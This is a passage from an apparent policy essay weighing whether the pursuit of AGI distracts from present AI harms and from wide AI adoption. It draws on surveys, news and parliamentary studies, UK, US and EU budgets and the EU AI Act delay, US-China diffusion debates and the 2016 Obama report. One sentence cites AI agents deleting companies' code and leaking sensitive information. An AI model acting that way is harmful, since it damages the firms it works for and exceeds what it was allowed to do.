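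The headlines had the intended effect, since people who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing it. But they didn't become less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and in the first study they became slightly more worried. In every group of the June study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

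One result in the table supports the critics. In the May study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that only just missed significance after the correction. The larger June study found a small change in the other direction, so the May result was probably noise. Critics could reply that only the May study had British participants and that nobody has repeated it in Britain.

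The more serious limitation is that participants rated each risk separately, so they could give extinction an extra point without taking one from anything else. A minister with money for twenty posts has to make that trade-off. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings in the earlier studies, but the published test of distraction uses the separate ratings. They also measured how five headlines affected people at a computer, while the critics were complaining about how months of coverage affected legislators. An official may worry about biased hiring software as much as before and still have no time or money to work on it.

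Another survey did force people to choose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn at random from 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last of six themes. This was an unwelcome result for Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand action on extinction risk. They also found very few Google searches for "AI extinction", even around the big public warnings. Since so few people look it up, extinction risk is unlikely to have drawn much public attention away from other problems.

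Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, said after Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in people's opinions, which the article tests, from distraction among groups that lobby governments, and he didn't think the second kind had happened either. He thought safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's 2023 executive order, though they were mostly unwilling to cooperate.

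His second point matters because the public may have little influence on AI policy. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people rank AI low among their concerns in surveys, and that elites and institutions mostly decide policy when the public isn't paying attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as a person, similarly distinguishes individuals from institutions. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves the question open for institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

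### Laws, searches and grants in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues drew on an online analysis from late 2023, when people on both sides were arguing about whether attention to AGI distracted from present problems, but hardly anyone had checked. Its author, who worked in AI governance and disclosed leaning towards the side worried about extinction, examined five kinds of evidence and called none of them conclusive.

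New policy was one test of whether concern about extinction had crowded out attention to present harms. Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference in the same months. The Bletchley summit fits the crowding-out hypothesis better, since three of its four sessions on risk concerned extreme dangers, although its organisers said that other bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

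The paper then examines Google searches from January 2022 onwards. General interest in AI raises searches for both extinction and bias, so the two could rise together even if attention to extinction reduced attention to bias. The paper therefore uses a model that accounts for general interest in AI and estimates the separate effect of extinction searches. When these rose by one standard deviation (a typical swing for that topic), searches for copyright fell by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.5. The estimated rise of 0.2 for "algorithmic bias" was hard to distinguish from zero, as were most of the other estimates.

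These effects are small. A change of 0.3 standard deviations would move a topic's ordinary week, ranked 50th out of 100, to about 62nd. Searches for copyright also rose considerably overall after the warnings, so attention to extinction would at most have slowed their growth.

The author had limited trust in the model. It works only if nothing else affects both kinds of search, and the author acknowledged that this was not true. For example, a lawsuit against an AI company could lead people to look up copyright in a week when nobody was talking about extinction. The estimate would then wrongly show that the lack of interest in extinction had caused the interest in copyright. In a check on the method, interest in extinction mostly raised searches for well-known writers on the subject, as expected, but the estimate for one of them was slightly negative.

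The pattern was similar on Twitter. Prominent critics of AI's present harms gained followers at least as fast during the months of extinction headlines as before, and three of them, including Whittaker and Bender, gained an unusual number around that time. But following someone is free, and follower counts don't measure funding.

Grants are more direct evidence on Buolamwini's claim about resources. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the extinction statement. Over the same period, its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would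 spend it. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so these figures mainly rule out a sudden collapse in funding. They don't show what the same groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The last comparison was with environmental policy, where people rarely complain that climate change distracts from air pollution. The author found this less reassuring than it sounds, because air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths and perhaps people should complain. One expert thought that rich countries turned to climate change after they had controlled their air pollution, and that poor countries never forgot about air pollution. We can infer little about AI from this, because ministers had to consider present problems and AGI at about the same time.

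The author came to think the whole debate was a mistake, because people who agreed about the size of each risk would have little left to argue about. That may be true of researchers, but a ministry has to write its budget while people still disagree about the risks, so it would benefit from knowing whether one programme is depriving another of money it needs.

### What newspapers and parliaments talk about

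Later studies cover more countries and a longer period. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and found 16,312 articles that mentioned some negative effect of AI. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of them, and in only 9% in Europe, which with the Middle East had the highest share. Societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation appeared in 50.6% of all the articles, and legal and rights problems such as discrimination and breaches of privacy in 32.9%. A language model sorted the articles and often disagreed with the human coders about the exact category, so the percentages are approximate, but such errors are unlikely to hide a heavy focus on existential risk.

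Environmental harm appeared in only 1.86% of the articles. That is a good case for thinking the press neglects this present harm, but there are too few articles on extinction to explain the neglect.

News coverage of AI did become more alarmed after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and that warnings became up to three times as common. More articles also mentioned unspecified "AI risks". Readers could take that phrase to mean killer robots or biased mortgage decisions, so it is difficult to tell whether the added alarm was about short-term or long-term risks. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish opinion pieces put more emphasis on short-term risks after ChatGPT's release, and that the long-term view had little presence.

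Averages over nearly three years could still miss a short burst of news about extinction. If extinction dominated the news for six weeks while a parliament was choosing its bills for the year, the effect could last long after the headlines stopped, and none of these studies tests for that.

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) gathered 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Attention to AI rose over those years, but even in 2026 speeches on AI and work made up less than 1% of all speeches.

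Chueri and Törnberg then looked at what members wanted to do about AI's effects on work. Of the responses they mentioned, 55.2% were about investing in AI or helping people and firms to use it, 21.8% about regulating or restricting it, 20.6% about training, and 2.3% about compensating people who lose out. Conservatives, liberals and the radical right mostly wanted to promote AI, while the radical left most clearly favoured restricting it. Parties in government favoured promotion more than opposition parties did.

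The study didn't measure talk of AGI, so it can't directly test whether such talk distracts from present problems. It does suggest that efforts to spread AI also compete with the hiring inspectors for attention and money. When members of parliament discuss AI at work and don't propose to regulate it, they are usually proposing to spread its use. A campaigner who blames doomsday stories for weak protection of workers may be mistaken about the cause.

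### Following the money

British spending decisions from the financial year 2023–24 make a useful comparison, because ministers announced money for all the relevant purposes within twelve months.

| Purpose | What the government announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | The taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute | £100 million to start |
| Regulating present uses | Help for existing regulators to build AI skills and tools | £10 million |
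| Adoption | AI tools for diagnosis in the National Health Service | £21 million |
| Computing | Public computing power for AI, over two years | £500 million |

The testers received ten times as much money as the regulators, which looks like the diversion Buolamwini described, but the two sums paid for different things. The £100 million paid for a new institute, which had about 30 technical staff by May 2024. The £10 million, which a committee of MPs called clearly insufficient, added to the budgets of regulators that already had offices, lawyers and inspectors. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law, had roughly 1,000 staff, and most of its income comes from fees that organisations pay to handle personal data. The technology department could not have moved that money to the institute.

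The Equality and Human Rights Commission would take up a case of discrimination by hiring software. Its budget was £17.1 million a year, the same in cash as in 2016, so inflation had been eroding its value for seven years before the government set up the taskforce. The commission was short of money for work on AI, but the cause must predate the government's interest in frontier models.

A government can announce funding without setting the money aside. After the 2024 election, the new Labour government shelved the £500 million for computing, the largest item in the table, along with £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It said that its predecessors had never set the money aside, though it later revived the Edinburgh project. Because the £500 million had never been budgeted, cutting it did not free that sum for the regulators.

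In the United States, by contrast, more money went to an agency that deals with present problems. For the financial year 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute and gave $455 million to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work. This 45-fold difference doesn't measure how much attention biased hiring software gets compared with frontier models, because the EEOC handles every kind of job discrimination, from harassment to unequal pay, and software accounts for a small part of its work.

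The Genesis Mission, Trump's plan to speed up science with AI, is the largest American programme considered here. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced more than $320 million for it, to pay for shared computing, scientific models and automated laboratories. Its purpose doesn't depend on AGI, so counting it as AGI spending would overstate how much money AGI diverts from present problems. If the mission takes money from anything, it is most likely from other research projects in the same department.

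For the same financial year, the Trump administration asked Congress for about $435 million for the EEOC, roughly $20 million less than the year before. In April 2025, Trump had ordered agencies to give low priority to cases of "disparate impact", in which a rule that looks neutral shuts out far more people from one group than another. Most complaints about hiring software take this form. His stated reasons were merit and equal treatment. Job applicants therefore lost some of their protection because of a dispute over civil rights law that is decades older than ChatGPT, not because money was moved to advanced AI through Genesis.

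Comparing the amounts spent on two programmes can't show that one caused the other. A critic would need evidence that the programmes share a budget, or a document showing that somebody moved money or posts between them. A comparison with similar countries that never set up a testing body would also help, but nobody seems to have made one.

The hypothesis is most plausible inside a single organisation. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had already published guidance on biased AI and had a limited number of people who understood the subject. In March 2024 civil-society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, wrote to the commerce secretary about the institute's priorities. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) explains their position that work on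 theoretical risks has to begin with the ways AI is hurting people now. It made sense to raise this with the institute, which had $10 million and therefore had to choose what to work on.

Britain is a clearer case of narrowing attention to present harms. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, which is a present harm. But the same announcement created a team to work with the Home Office on other present harms, including crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make child abuse images. Ministers gave national security as the reason for the change.

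### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The largest recent setback for applied AI regulation was the European Union's delay of its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or helps decide who gets public benefits. Under the AI Act of 2024, companies that make or use these systems were to meet most of their duties from 2 August 2026. The duties include checking the data for bias, keeping records and making sure a person can overrule the software. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for these systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

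The European Commission gave practical reasons when it proposed the delay in November 2025. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that set out how to comply, and many national governments had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission argued that without standards or guidance, companies would face higher costs and might prepare for the wrong requirements. For example, a maker of hiring software could have spent a year testing for bias by one method and then found that the standard specified another.

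Politics also played a part. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission was also trying to cut the burden of regulation across the economy, after a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, on how far Europe had fallen behind the United States. Critics of the delay accused the Commission of giving in to industry and to American pressure. Officials did not cite AGI as a reason for the delay, and the critics mostly did not blame it either.

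The Commission talked about standards and costs, though it could easily have mentioned AGI. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had said in May 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. She could have argued that the Act was out of date, or that staff should move to something more urgent. The same amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026, so lawmakers were still dealing with a present harm that voters could easily picture.

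The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models, including extra ones for the most powerful, took effect on time in August 2025, and the omnibus left them largely in place. The rules for hiring software were delayed by sixteen months. Someone who believes that AGI distracts from present problems could cite this difference as evidence. Another explanation is that the frontier rules were simpler to start, because they affect a small number of companies and a code of practice was ready, whereas the high-risk rules reach thousands of firms and 27 national administrations.

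The two may still have competed in one place, the Commission's AI Office, which ran the drafting of the code for general-purpose models and also had to produce guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The code came out in July 2025, about two months late. The Commission then missed its February 2026 deadline for the guidelines. If the same lawyers worked on both, work on the code may have delayed the guidelines, but confirming this would require the office's staffing records. The missing standards and the unappointed national authorities would have held up the high-risk rules anyway.

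## Does the pursuit of AGI cost a country the gains from using AI widely?

Some critics of American AI policy worry more that the country will miss the benefits of AI than that it will neglect the harms. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu argue that AGI distracts American technology companies while China concentrates on practical uses of AI. Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line". Richard Gray and Michael Gary collect these arguments in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Gray and Gary agree that the two countries have different aims but doubt that China has spread AI more widely than the United States has.

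If the critics are right, a country could build the most capable AI and still end up poorer and weaker than a rival that used slightly less capable AI more effectively.

### Why spreading a technology may matter more than inventing it

Much of the theory behind this worry comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can spread through a whole economy. Ding thinks most of the gains from such a technology come as it spreads, and go to the country that gets it into the most workplaces. The usual account is that the country that invents a major technology grows rich earlier, on the profits of the new industries it dominates.

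One of Ding's cases is the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in chemistry, and by 1914 its firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States had no comparable lead in science, yet it overtook Britain as the largest industrial power. Ding gives much of the credit to machine tools, the machines that cut metal to an exact shape. American manufacturers used them to make guns, then sewing machines and bicycles, and eventually cars. A factory that could make identical parts no longer needed a craftsman to file each one until it fitted.

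Manufacturers needed people who could set up these machines and adapt them to each new product. The United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers in its colleges, many of them at the land-grant colleges that Congress had supported since 1862, and engineers' associations agreed on standard sizes for parts such as screws. Ding calls this "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools, training and professional bodies that let ordinary engineers use specialist knowledge.

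Ding would judge countries' progress in AI the same way. In an interview reprinted in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he complains that journalists and officials look at research spending, university rankings and highly cited papers. He would rather know which country can spread new methods from its leading laboratories to small businesses in Iowa or the inland Chinese province of Qinghai.

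The gains from using a new technology widely take a long time to arrive. Ding points out that electricity raised American productivity only about four decades after the first electric dynamo. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts, which saved them little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

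Ding's theory rests on only three industrial revolutions, and a country's rise has many causes. The United States also had plenty of coal and iron, a huge home market and millions of immigrants, so its engineering colleges may explain less than he thinks. The atomic bomb also shows that an invention can change the balance of power without being widely adopted. People who want to race to AGI tend to think it would be more like the bomb than the dynamo, because a country with a decisive military advantage would not have to wait for small businesses to adopt the technology.

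### A marathon instead of a sprint

Ding turned the theory into policy advice in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), which calls for a national strategy to spread AI. He argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. He expects a "diffusion marathon" that lasts for decades and has no obvious finish line, while many people in American national security picture a sprint of a few years in which the first country to build AGI gains a permanent lead. According to Ding, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, described AGI as having "God-like powers".

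He considers human capital, the skills of a country's workers, the key to winning it. On that reasoning, a community college that trains two hundred technicians to fit AI cameras to production lines could do more for the country than another celebrated researcher would. The technicians would play a role like that of the mechanical engineers who set up machine tools.

The United States already has some institutions that could spread AI across the country. SeedAI's *AI-Ready America Workshop Report* lists the Cooperative Extension System, through which universities have sent advisers to farmers and rural businesses for more than a century. The roughly 100 experts at the workshop thought such networks could do this, but found them short of staff, training and steady funding. Digital Watch's *National AI readiness initiative introduced in the US* describes a newer federal programme that will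 pay for up to 56 hubs to coordinate adoption in the states and territories. Each hub can receive up to $1 million a year for three years, so the hubs will cost at most $168 million.

Ding gives Donald Trump's AI Action Plan some credit for naming slow adoption as the main bottleneck. But he compares the plan to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out", because he thinks the administration has done far more to damage the country's ability to spread AI over the coming decades than to improve it.

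In Washington, "diffusion" can also mean spreading American AI abroad. When Sullivan more recently described the contest with China as "more about diffusion", he meant embedding American systems in other countries, as Culbreth (2026) explains in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded that May, limited other countries' access to American technology. A government could succeed at exporting AI without making its own small firms any better equipped to use it.

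People also disagree about how quickly countries can put new AI to use. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published two scenarios for 2028 and argued that a state could deploy new military AI abilities "in weeks, not years". Ding replied in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, that electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He added that in his years in the field people had always said AGI was two years away.

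One of Ding's readers objected that he had dismissed the possibility of AI improving itself. This is a serious objection because the technologies in Ding's history could not help to install themselves, as a dynamo could not redesign the factory around it. An AI system that wrote the software, trained the staff and planned the new layout might greatly shorten the time a country needs to adopt AI widely.

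Ding responds by citing an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around giving it goals and checking the results. Ding asks how long it would take a whole economy or army to make the same changes. But the engineers finished the product, and they work at a company that could adjust within months. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people have to reorganise their work than that doing so takes decades.

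### What China's plans ask for

In its 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, China's State Council (the national cabinet) set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). The plan also covered practical uses, such as the self-driving vehicles and better rail systems that Culbreth mentions. Chinese leaders were therefore trying to lead in both inventing and using AI.

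China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 put much more weight on using AI. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes the policy's goal as 70% AI penetration across the economy by 2027. The State Council's text applies the 70% more narrowly, to AI agents, "intelligent terminals" such as phones with AI built in, and similar products. The target rises to 90% by 2030. Consumers could help meet it by replacing their phones, even if factories did not change how they work.

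China's fifteenth five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, makes "embodied AI" (AI in robots, vehicles and other machines) a target industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

Much of the help for companies comes from local governments. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) reports that cities including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen give AI start-ups vouchers towards the cost of renting computing time. The vouchers are typically worth $140,000 to $200,000 each. The institute presents them as part of an effort to speed up adoption, but a start-up could also use its voucher to develop a new model.

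Some Chinese scholars draw the contrast with America more sharply than the plans do. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, compares the American pursuit of AGI to a quest for divine enlightenment and praises China for building specialised systems that bring tangible returns. The political scientist Hao Chen told the Harvard Kennedy School in an interview that diffusion, not AGI, is the "end game", although he sees several contests going on at once. In a working paper, he and Meg Rithmire describe Chinese policy as "diffusion-forward". According to a summary of the paper by Harvard Business School's AI Institute, China treats AI as an input to production that could reshape factories, robotics and logistics.

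A drive for adoption can waste money too. Gray and Gary report that local governments provide about 80% of the state support that Chinese firms compete for, and that they tend to back whole sectors, so many companies enter at once and push prices down. Total profits in electric vehicles fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. Support is also unpredictable, since 34% of industries receive it for only one year. A robot maker that expects its subsidy to end next year has good reason to sell as many machines as it can now, even to factories that are not ready to use them.

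### Is China also trying to build AGI?

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese AI at the Brookings Institution, told the New York Times in May 2026 that "China is running a different kind of race", a remark that Culbreth quotes. Brookings argues in more detail that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption, and building AI into physical products. They give away most of their leading models and charge for services around them. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself, and several robotics firms plan to make thousands of humanoid robots. Brookings treats two executives who do talk about AGI, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba, as exceptions.

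This evidence is mostly about what companies sell. On government policy, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target. They also argue that most influential policy advisers see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They found no sign of a large state project to build AGI, like the one an advisory commission recommended to the US Congress in 2024.

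Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) partly disagree. They accept that China is ahead in spreading AI and that American companies rely too heavily on large language models, but they deny that China has played down AGI. They point to state support for several routes to it, including systems modelled on the brain, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI. They also cite well-known Chinese scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Tan Tieniu, who think embodied AI is the most likely way to reach an early form of AGI because a machine that moves around in the world can keep learning from it.

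Brookings sees a robot in a Shenzhen warehouse as evidence that China cares about practical uses, while CSET thinks the same robot may also be a step towards AGI. China's leaders could have both purposes in mind. But subsidizing warehouse robots would make sense even if AGI were impossible, so the robots alone can't show that the government is aiming at AGI.

Official language is also ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot.

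China's chip policy may be better evidence of what Beijing expects from AGI. Brookings reports that after Washington relaxed its controls on sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI to decide the contest within a few years would probably have bought as many as it could. Limiting imports makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest and wants its own suppliers.

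The evidence suggests that China supports research that could lead to AGI and, as CSET's researchers argue, has the ambition to build it. But it also suggests that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that China isn't treating AGI as an emergency. This could change quickly if China's leaders came to believe that AGI was close. China might also keep a crash programme secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, though the data centres and power stations would be hard to hide.

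### Which country uses AI more?

If Americans' interest in AGI were slowing their adoption of AI, they should be behind China. Surveys give conflicting results on whether they are. Gray and Gary compare three surveys, one by the software company SAS with Coleman Parkes Research, one by the consultancy McKinsey, and one by Microsoft.

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
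| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations that use generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who regularly use AI at work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | People of working age who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China is ahead in one survey, level in another and well behind in the third. The surveys count different things. The SAS survey, for example, counts a company as a user even if only one department has tried a chatbot. SAS found slightly more American than Chinese organisations that had fully built AI into their work. In McKinsey's survey, 25% of respondents in Greater China and 15% in North America used AI only for work, while 31% in Greater China and 42% in North America used it both at work and privately.

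Microsoft estimates use from the data its products send back and adjusts for people who use other devices. This probably works better for the United States than for China, where many people use AI through Chinese phone apps that Microsoft can't observe. Microsoft's percentage implies about 150 million Chinese users of working age. China's official internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025. That count includes children and pensioners, but they can hardly account for the whole difference.

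Culbreth reports Microsoft's estimate that 31.3% of the working-age population in the United States used AI in the first quarter of 2026. This was five percentage points higher than the figure published in November, but the country ranked only 21st of 147, behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1%. Few of the countries ahead of it build leading models, so a country evidently doesn't need its own frontier developers for its people to use AI. The ranking can't show, however, whether having those developers slows adoption at home.

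None of these figures measures how much AI changes the way a firm works. In American census data cited by the Atlantic Council, 38% of firms in the information sector use AI, compared with 13% in manufacturing and about 8% in transport. These figures are much lower than the SAS figure of 65%, partly because the census covers many small businesses that surveys of large companies leave out.

Comparisons of equipment also conflict. China had 2,027,200 factory robots in 2024 and the United States had 393,700, according to Gray and Gary. But China's lead per worker is much smaller because it has many more factory workers, and many robots repeat a fixed movement without using AI. The United States is ahead in cloud computing, which firms often need to use AI on a large scale. Ding puts the share of Chinese businesses that use cloud computing at half the American share.

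Ding and CSET disagree about which country is ahead. CSET's researchers think China is spreading AI faster, while Ding has written for years about a Chinese "diffusion deficit". In 2023 he told a Senate committee, in testimony titled *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, that China looked far from being a technological superpower when judged by its ability to spread technology. He wants the United States to get better at spreading technology, though it may already do this better than China. The figures don't support the stronger complaint that American interest in AGI has let China pull ahead in everyday use.

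### Who pays for the pursuit of AGI?

Another problem with the complaint is that a country doesn't have one budget. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba plans to spend just over $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent around $80 billion in 2025. This is private money, and Congress can't move the American companies' share from data centres to training schemes.

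Not all of the spending on data centres is for AGI. Companies use data centres to answer customers' questions as well as to train new models, and would need many of them even if AI stopped improving. The hope of AGI probably makes investors willing to pay for more data centres, but the companies' accounts don't show how many more.

The federal government has much less AGI money to redirect, since neither the adoption hubs nor the Genesis Mission for science depends on AGI being possible. To spend ten times as much on hubs, Congress would have to take the money from another programme or borrow it.

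Private spending can still harm the rest of the economy. Brookings mentions concerns that data centres raise energy prices and draw investment away from other uses. A factory owner who wants to install AI-controlled machines may have to wait behind a data centre for a grid connection. Engineers who earn very high salaries at a frontier developer are also unlikely to take a job helping a regional hospital group.

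Gray and Gary report that American economic output, excluding information-processing equipment and software, grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. Growth would not necessarily have been that low without investment in data centres, because some of the workers and money would have gone elsewhere. The country also imports many of the chips, and imports don't add to its output.

The larger danger is a crash. Gray and Gary worry that the United States has committed itself to one approach, which depends on expensive chips, huge data centres and models that keep improving as they get bigger. If investors lost confidence in that approach, even firms that had never tried to build AGI could find it harder to borrow. The data centres would remain, as fibre-optic cables did after the dot-com crash, but AI chips become outdated much sooner than cables.

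Companies also use the race to seek favourable policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that companies cite the danger of losing to China when they ask for more energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted material. These policies may cost the Treasury little, but they can harm other people, such as job applicants if a state drops a rule that would have protected them.

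### Do better models lead to wider use?

Supporters of frontier research can reply that a country doesn't have to choose between pursuing AGI and using AI widely, because better models create new uses. When AI agents lost track of a task after ten minutes, a company could not give one a day's programming, even with help from government advisers. Customers' payments then help fund the next model.

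But these payments cover only part of the cost. Gray and Gary note that companies such as OpenAI have reached very high valuations on limited revenue, so investors pay for much of the research. Some invest because they expect AGI, and their money probably keeps prices low for people who use AI only for everyday tasks such as spreadsheets. If so, the pursuit of AGI subsidises adoption for as long as these investors keep funding the companies.

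The benefits of developing advanced AI may not stay in the country that pays for it. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of large-scale "distillation", or training a model on the output of a stronger one. Brookings considers distillation only part of the reason Chinese models are so good, since their developers have also published real technical advances. American companies can benefit from Chinese work too. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, and so benefits from methods that Chinese developers learned partly because American export controls left them short of chips. This fits Ding's theory, because other countries can often use an invention they did not pay for.

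Better models also help some firms much more than others. A law firm can start using a new model the day it comes out. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* points out that adoption in factories often requires software and machinery designed for that site, along with changes in how people work. The census figures fit this pattern, since the information sector uses AI about three times as much as manufacturing, although firms in both can buy the same models. The CSIS paper argues that the United States needs both a supply of good AI and faster adoption.

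Wide use of AI can also do harm. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) interprets Ding's marathon as the stage after the sprint, when countries live with the AI they have built. He argues that the benefit that counts is the one left after accidents, misuse and disruption. He cites cases of AI agents deleting companies' code and leaking sensitive information, and a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only one in five firms already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

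Suppose one country gets advanced AI two years before another, and each gains 10 units a year from it. The leader loses 4 of those units to accidents and fraud and keeps 6, while the follower has better safeguards, so it loses 2 and keeps 8. Eight years after the leader started, each has kept 48 units in total, and the follower is ahead from then on. These numbers are invented, and the follower might never catch up if AGI gave the leader a decisive advantage in its first two years. Without such an advantage, inspectors who stop firms from buying faulty hiring software could increase a country's gains from AI even if they lower its adoption rate.

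## Would the same policies be right whether or not AGI is near?

A government could avoid much of this argument if the same policies were right whether or not AGI is coming. The Obama administration took roughly this view in October 2016, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The council wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not those fears were justified.

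If the council was right that the same policies are needed whether or not AGI is near, the distraction hypothesis is mostly wrong, because money spent on preparing for AGI would fund the same policies as money spent on near-term AI.

### The argument in steps

The council made its case in a single paragraph and left some of the reasoning unstated. In full, it goes something like this:

1. AGI is at least decades away.
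2. The security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI are milder forms of the problems a superintelligent system would cause.
3. People who deal with the milder problems will build up the skills and institutions they need for the severe ones.
4. The main thing this leaves out is research on longer-term risks, which the government can fund now.
5. If AGI does approach, there will be signs of it, and enough time to act on them.
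6. So worry about superintelligence gives the government almost no reason to change what it does today.

For the fourth and fifth steps, the council recommended more money for basic and long-term AI research. It also asked a group of officials to watch for milestones and report to senior leaders, and asked companies to tell the government when they were likely to reach one. Researchers had suggested milestones such as a robot that could do the full range of housework as well as a person, or a single method that did the work of several separate ones. Another was a system that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then learn to write Russian poetry much more quickly.

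The argument's first step, that AGI is "at least decades" away, is the weakest. In a covering letter, two of Obama's advisers called it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years (before 2036). The council's own evidence was less firm. The council cited expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away, a survey in which half the AI researchers thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2040, and a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The review's finding is as good a reason to distrust the "at least decades" claim as it is to distrust early dates for AGI.

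Ten years later, a single language model can translate, write poetry and write software, so two of the three signs have arguably appeared, though the robot has not. The council's advice could still have been right for 2016. But under its argument, a government could wait only while the signs were absent, so anyone who repeats its conclusion today has to defend the argument's first step again.

### Objections in 2016

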